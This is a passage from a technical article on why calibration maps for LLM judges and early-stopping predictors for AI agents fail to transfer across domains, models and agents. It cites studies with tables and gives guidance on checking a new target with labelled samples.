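A and B have the same accuracy and the same mean score but need different maps, because the judge is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in B. Accuracy is 16 points higher in C than in A, yet A's map is still perfect for C. Afrin and Shihab prove the same point with a more extreme case, where the accuracy gap is zero and the calibration error is 50 points.

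### No guarantee without labels from the new domain

The judge's scores have the same distribution in A and B, so a developer who has only unlabelled scores from B cannot tell that the map is wrong. Using the full text of the answers does not always solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab consider new answers that all look the same to the judge, of which either a quarter or three quarters are correct. Any procedure without new labels must give the same probability in both cases, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

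Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy on the new data only if an assumption about the shift also determines how likely each label is for each new input. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions. The same data can be compatible with both but imply a different accuracy under each.

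Their practical method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share of new examples above the same threshold to estimate accuracy on the new data. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times more precise than those of earlier methods, so it can help detect a drop in accuracy. But even a perfect estimate of accuracy could not guarantee that a calibration map is correct, as domains A and B show.

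### Judges on eight kinds of questions

Afrin and Shihab tested transfer between eight domains, including school maths, reading comprehension, summaries and programming. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions from each domain, and eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters rated each answer between 0 and 1. Afrin and Shihab fitted calibration maps on 24 answers from one domain and tested them on 24 answers from another, for 448 combinations of judge, old domain and new domain. They used the other 16 answers from the new domain to estimate the accuracy gap or, for comparison, to fit a new map. More judges and a second answering model brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

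The table shows the average change from the raw scores in the 448 main transfers. Negative numbers are improvements, and the last column counts the transfers in which the Brier score got worse.

| Correction | Brier score | Log loss | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, one old domain | −0.147 | −3.87 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, seven old domains | −0.163 | −3.92 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, one old domain | −0.052 | −2.56 | 34% |
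| Beta calibration, one old domain | −0.046 | −2.18 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, one old domain | −0.078 | −3.11 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 new labels | −0.171 | −3.90 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 new labels | −0.136 | −2.32 | 12% |

The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50 percent. Temperature scaling on one old domain lowered the average to 0.267, and using 16 new labels lowered it to 0.243. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from making extreme scores less extreme. The large changes in log loss have the same cause, because a completely confident wrong score had a log loss of 13.8 even after the researchers moved it one millionth away from 0 or 1.

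Platt scaling transferred worse because its offset also reflects the share of answers that were correct in the old domain. In a fifth of the fits its slope was nearly zero, so the map gave almost every answer the same probability. If 10 percent of the answers are correct in the old domain and 90 percent in the new one, a map that always returns 0.10 has a Brier score of 0.73 in the new domain. The offset helps when the fit and the test use the same question set, and in that setting Shen's small language models usually did better with Platt scaling than with temperature scaling.

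Two remedies that need no new labels did not help. Importance weighting gave the same average Brier score as plain Platt scaling because the domains' questions had too little wording in common. Applying a label-shift correction to the raw scores raised their Brier score by 0.023.

The accuracy gap was a weak predictor of how Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 for answers from the second model, Llama-3.2-1B. The raw Brier score on the 16 new labels predicted more reliably how good the corrected scores would be, but a developer who has those labels can fit a temperature to them instead.

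Platt scaling fitted on an old domain did more harm to better judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299, and the old scaling made it worse in 55 percent of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, the old scaling raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284 on average, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it to 0.180. The 0.180 figure comes from only eight fits, one per domain, each counted seven times among the 56 transfers.

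Afrin and Shihab also turned their lower limit into a statistical test that rejects a map when its error must exceed a tolerance. For K candidate maps, n labels and an error probability of δ, each measured average gets a margin of

ε = √( ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / (2n) )

With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44. The test subtracts six of these margins, or 2.7, from an accuracy gap that cannot exceed 1, so it cannot reject any map. Even with 1,024 labels in each domain, it detected only 13 percent of the maps whose error exceeded 10 points, so a map that it does not reject may still be bad.

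The study is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy gaps than for any particular correction. Each transfer has only 24 test answers, all from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The judges saw at most 300 characters of each answer, which can cut off the final number in a maths solution and make judging artificially hard. In the summary and common-misconception sets, the labels came from word overlap and a small model's verdict. The experiments cannot show how much correction a current frontier judge needs when it grades a current model.

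### The same judge on another model's answers

A judge may need a new correction even when the questions stay the same, because some models' mistakes are harder to spot than others'. This matters when evaluators use a judge to estimate a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer with probability s, rejects a wrong one with probability r, and accepts a share p of all answers. The model's true accuracy is then

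(p + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction can remain valid when the test data changes if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Evaluators could then estimate s and r once and reuse them for every model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested such reuse with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on biology questions, but with Mistral Large as the judge and shared values of s and r, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95 percent interval, 19 to 49 points). The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator s + r − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

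A method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. On maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the method with separate labels put it 0.9 points behind. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates separately for each model.

Calibration methods that use more information than the judge's score can also fail to transfer. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate from a judge's internal state whether its verdict is right. With Qwen 32B as the judge, the probe had an ECE of 0.059 on JudgeBench, a difficult set it had not been trained on, compared with 0.107 for the judge's stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, the probe had an ECE of 0.106, compared with only 0.027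 for stated confidence. The probe had learned to give conservative estimates, which were too low when the judge was usually right.

### Stopping an agent's run early

Testing an agent on a large benchmark can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost with two classifiers, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure. After each step, the classifiers use features such as the number of edits, recent error messages and the text of the agent's actions. Platt scaling, fitted on held-out runs of other agents, converts the classifiers' scores into probabilities. If either probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted outcome.

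Shi and colleagues tested the classifiers on agents that were not in the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a threshold of 0.95 saved 26 percent of steps, and 95 percent of the predictions were right. The classifiers transferred less well to agents with a new scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, predictions of success at a threshold of 0.85 were right 82 percent of the time for new models and 69 percent for new scaffolds. Calibrated predictions would have been right at least 85 percent of the time.

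In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a predictor of this design on 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents, applied it to the tenth with a threshold of 0.95, and repeated this for every agent. The gap in the next table is the average confidence at stopping minus the share of correct predictions. The last column shows the gap after a label-shift correction that uses the new agent's true success rate.

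| Prediction | Agent | Early stops | Gap (points) | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | All ten | 2,465 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Success | gpt-5-mini | 235 | 18.6 | 14.2 |
| Failure | All ten | 357 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| Failure | claude-4.5-opus-high | 61 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Failure | claude-opus-4.6 | 41 | 11.1 | 10.5 |

For nine of the ten agents, success predictions carried over with gaps below 10 points. The exception was gpt-5-mini, where only 78 percent of predicted successes were real. Failure predictions were less reliable overall, though all were right for gemini-3-flash-high. Nearly half of the wrong ones were for gemini-3-pro. All of that agent's test runs counted as successes, so Cao excluded its failure predictions when counting the large gaps.

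The ten predictors had different training data, which could explain some of the differences. For each pair of agents, Cao therefore trained one predictor on the other eight and applied it to both. The median difference between two agents' corrected gaps was 1.8 points for success predictions, across all 45 pairs, and 3.9 points for failure predictions, across the 35 pairs with enough data. Cao concludes that the audit found no broad differences between agents. But a median over pairs could hardly reveal a single bad agent, because each agent appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs.

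Success predictions for gpt-5-mini were overconfident in all nine pairs, by a median of 13.8 points. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the overconfidence from 11.3 to 17.0 points, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. Failure predictions for claude-opus-4.6 were overconfident in all eight pairs with enough data, by a median of 11.1 points. These pairs vary the training agents but reuse the same agent's runs, so they are not independent confirmations. The evidence is much stronger for gpt-5-mini than for claude-opus-4.6, whose share of correct failure predictions is based on only 41 early stops and has a standard error of more than 5 points.

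An error of this size can distort a benchmark result. About 51 of the 235 successes predicted for gpt-5-mini were failures. Counting them as successes would raise its success rate on 500 tasks by roughly 10 points, minus the effect of any successes the predictor counted as failures. Shi and colleagues, with a somewhat different predictor, report an average error of only 1.1 points per agent over 16 agents, but a 10-point error for one agent would add only about 0.6 points to such an average.

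The TerminalBench results neither confirmed nor refuted the two errors. The predictor made no success predictions for gpt-5-mini there, and its gap on 45 failure predictions for claude-opus-4.6 was 6.2 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 25.6. The gap was small for most of the 27 models with enough failure predictions, with a median size of 1.0 point. Cao did not test any recalibration method, and the audit does not establish why the predictor failed on gpt-5-mini or whether a few labels from that agent would have fixed it.

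### New tasks for a known agent

The agent can also stay the same while its tasks change. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a logistic regression that uses 48 features of an agent's token probabilities to estimate whether a completed run succeeded. The table compares a regression fitted on another task with one fitted on the new task.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted on new task | AUC, transferred | AUC, fitted on new task |
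|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Two of the transfers, between SimpleQA and HotpotQA and between MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA, worked at least as well as a new fit. The first two tasks both require looking up facts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that short answers made the other two similar. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the transferred regression ranked runs as well as a newly fitted one, but its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points. The agent probably succeeded far less often there than on MMLU-Pro.

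Fitting on more varied tasks improved calibration. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, a regression fitted on seven question sets together had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one fitted on GAIA itself. Its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.245 compared with 0.233, so it distinguished less well between successes and failures.

### Checking a new target with 100 or 400 labels

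An evaluator can find such failures by labelling a random sample from the new domain or agent. If the aim is to automate decisions, the sample should come from the cases the system would decide without review, such as answers that a judge would accept automatically. If a quarter of cases are above the threshold for automatic decisions, a random sample of 400 from all cases contains only about 100 of these. For early stopping, the evaluator can let randomly chosen runs finish and compare their outcomes with the predictions.

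Suppose the average confidence in a sample of n predictions is 90 percent, and the evaluator has decided in advance to accept accuracy within 5 points of that average. If most of the predictions have similar confidence and a share p of the sample is correct, the standard error of the gap between average confidence and accuracy is about √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Labels | Right | Gap | 95 percent interval | Decision |
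|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 1 point | −5 to 7 points | unclear |
| 400 | 356 | 1 point | −2 to 4 points | automate |
| 100 | 81 | 9 points | 1 to 17 points | unclear |
| 400 | 324 | 9 points | 5 to 13 points | recalibrate |

One hundred labels are too few to rule out an unacceptable gap in the first case or an acceptable one in the third. People should keep reviewing the judge's verdicts, or let the agent's runs finish, until the check passes on a larger sample.

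The simple formula is unreliable when nearly all predictions are right. For 98 correct predictions out of 100, it gives an interval of 95.3 to 100.7 percent, while the exact Clopper–Pearson interval is 93.0 to 99.8 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for small evaluations and recommends better frequentist or Bayesian intervals. The intervals are also too narrow if many questions concern the same document.

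Errors can cancel and leave a small average gap, as in domain B, where A's map gives the right average but is 15 points off at both scores. The evaluator should therefore also compare confidence with accuracy in two or three ranges of confidence. If the check fails, the evaluator can use some of the labels to fit a new temperature and the rest to test it.

Evaluators need to check each domain or agent separately and report each result. If an evaluator splits 100 labels evenly among ten agents, each agent gets ten, and at 90 percent accuracy the standard error for one agent is 9.5 percentage points. The pooled gap could then be small while a large gap for one agent, such as gpt-5-mini, goes undetected.

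Separate checks can use up much of the saving from early stopping. Cao's predictor stopped only 235 of gpt-5-mini's runs with a predicted success, so a check on 400 such runs would have been impossible. Letting 100 of them finish would have given up about 40 percent of those early stops. It would probably have revealed the 18.6-point gap, since the interval would have been about ±8 points, but it could not have confirmed a gap below 5 points. A separate check is easier to justify for a judge that will grade many thousands of answers in the same domain.
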